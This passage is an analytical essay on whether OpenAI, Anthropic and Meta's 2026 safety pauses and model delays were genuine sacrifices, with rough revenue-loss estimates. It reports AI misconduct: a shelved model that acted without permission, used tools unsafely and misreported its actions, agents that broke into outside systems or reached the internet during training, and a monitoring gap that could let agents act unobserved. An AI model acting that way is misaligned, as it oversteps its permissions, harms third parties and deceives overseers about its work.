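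Outside evaluators soon gave reason to doubt that OpenAI's defences had been as strong as the company thought. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

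OpenAI's management announced both pauses, and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is not publicly known to have ordered either. However, the company's staffing may have shifted away from safety. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*). A company can move specialists to other teams without cutting their work, so the effect on safety depends on what those people do now and whether anyone is still responsible for the whole assessment.

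### The shelved model

In late September, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. It sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or inaccurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The September 20 incident involved a different model, so this decision came from ordinary pre-release testing.

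The same training seems to have caused both the improvement and the fault. The new model was less likely to give up on a hard task, and Jain said it was difficult to make an agent persistent and still keep it within its permissions (Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). OpenAI planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17 (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)). Customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released the version it scrapped. They could still use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

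This is good evidence that a failed test can stop a commercial release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that the company will give something up to protect outsiders, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did would also hurt OpenAI's business by angering customers. A better test would be whether OpenAI held back a model that pleased every customer but made an attack on somebody else more likely.

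### Delays at Anthropic and Meta

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In a post on August 31, it said it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks) for several weeks. The company also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

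Those engineers are about 3% of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September. If each costs the company $1 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a full year of their time costs $150 million. But much of their work would benefit Anthropic anyway, so the company would be giving up only part of that $150 million for the sake of outsiders.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company told TechCrunch that it had decided this independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This may be the clearest case of voluntary restraint in 2026, but the evidence for it is the company's own brief statement. The delay may have cost little at first, because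 a company short of chips can use the freed ones to serve paying customers. Its revenue could rise for a few months before the lack of a new model starts to reduce it.

Mark Zuckerberg said on September 15 that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so he had an interest in showing that companies could be careful on their own. Since he controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, no board or investor could have forced the delay on him. Outsiders can't distinguish the delay from an ordinary late product without knowing how long it lasted and what Meta did in that time.

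### How voluntary the delays were

| Decision | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks for most release training, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent reached the internet during training | 11 days |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Permanent, but a successor came out on November 17 |
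| Anthropic's paused training environments | Followed break-ins during tests | Several weeks |
| Anthropic's delayed pretraining | No incident, according to the company | Six weeks |
| Meta's delayed model | Safety and security concerns, according to Zuckerberg | Unclear |

California's law gave no regulator the power to order these delays, so in that sense the companies chose them. But the law penalises a large developer that breaks its own frontier safety policy. OpenAI's April 2025 policy required safeguards during development as well as at release for any model that reached the critical level. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached that level, carrying on as before could have been illegal.

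The incidents also gave both companies selfish reasons to stop. A developer whose agents break into other organisations risks lawsuits and lost customers, and OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Even a company that cared only about profit might have paused for a week or two. Only the extra time the companies took beyond that might be a sacrifice, and nobody outside them can measure it.

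The threat of regulation is harder to assess. Companies under public scrutiny benefit from a record of restraint, which they can use to argue that they need no new rules or to influence the rules that legislators write. Zuckerberg's statement fits the first motive. OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests for common standards fit the second, but both companies would also want common standards if they sincerely feared falling behind competitors by being careful.

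OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training in August, so each probably lost less ground to the other than if it had slowed alone. Nothing suggests that they agreed to do this. Both had found similar faults in their models within a few weeks, and a developer that had found none would have had no reason to wait.

### What a two-week delay might cost

Anthropic's growth gives a rough idea of what a delay is worth. Its revenue rose from about $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third. Suppose that a delay had set this growth back by two weeks. A quarter has 13 weeks, so if revenue grows by a constant percentage each week, the loss in the third quarter is

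16.8 × (1 − (11.5/16.8)^(2/13)) ≈ 0.95,

or about $0.95 billion. That is more than twice the higher of the earlier rough estimates for all of Anthropic's safety computing in 2025. With the same growth rate, a six-week setback would cost about $2.7 billion in the quarter.

The calculation assumes that all the growth depends on new models arriving on time. If only half of it does, and the rest comes from customers finding more uses for existing models, the two-week loss falls to about $0.48 billion. Some customers would also buy later instead of not at all. A pause in training doesn't necessarily delay a release by the same amount, because staff can use the time to test the model or fix faults they would have had to fix anyway.

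The true cost could also be higher. If Anthropic stayed two weeks behind its old growth path and kept growing at the same rate, it would lose a further $1.4 billion in the next quarter. Customers who switched to a competitor during the delay might never return. A late model can delay the next one, since developers now use their models for much of their research.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11% (thezvi), so $0.95 billion of revenue brought in, on average, roughly $100 million of operating profit. But the company has to pay for most of its computing power whether or not it uses it, so a delay would save few costs and the lost profit could be much closer to $0.95 billion.

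The actual figures don't show what Anthropic's August pause cost. Revenue rose by about 45% in the quarter that included the pause, which was slow only by Anthropic's standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to customers disliking some of its models and worrying about how it keeps data, and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. A few weeks without some training environments would probably have affected later models more than that quarter's sales.

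### Whether one company can slow down alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, developers to coordinate on how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic unilaterally committed to only the first of these. Altman promised to match that commitment and agreed that the industry should pace itself. A staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier," also said that one firm cannot slow down alone.

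Of the three steps, the one Anthropic took by itself required the least sacrifice. Evaluators may embarrass a company, but they don't hold back its products unless someone acts on what they find. The letter could also make a coordinated slowdown easier, because leaders who fear that researchers will leave for a faster competitor should worry less if many of those researchers want everyone to slow down.

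In its October prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it expects customers to reward safety and that it needs continuous releases to stay at the frontier. These claims can both be true, because customers who would pay for a more reliable model may still not pay a developer to release its next one two months late. The market would then reward safety work that fits between releases but penalize work that delays them.

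The prospectus also gives Anthropic a reason to hurry its own research. Mowshowitz interprets it as Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its competitors unless it "closes the loop" by having its models build better models. He also concludes that Anthropic won't pace development unilaterally. Six weeks without new pretraining would be a large sacrifice for a company that believes it must close the loop to compete. If the delay happened as Anthropic described, it is therefore better evidence of sincerity than the essay.

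OpenAI made a similar case for common rules on November 30. It said in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. It proposed limiting how capable AI could become relative to people and requiring developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Hours earlier, Amodei had presented his own proposals for legislation on the pace of development.

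Such limits need a shared measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's own figures. Publishing them was a small commercial sacrifice because, as he acknowledged, it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026)). But outsiders can't check the figures, because they come from tests on OpenAI's private code, and developers use different test data. Pachocki also noted that a model can become more capable by reasoning step by step without improving its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

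The events of 2026 suggest that the companies can do more alone than they claim. OpenAI stopped training its best models for 11 days and gave up a planned release, and in November it was still raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A developer can evidently survive a delay of a few weeks that its competitors don't share. No leading developer has yet tried a six-month delay, and the argument that nobody can slow down alone is most plausible for delays of that length.
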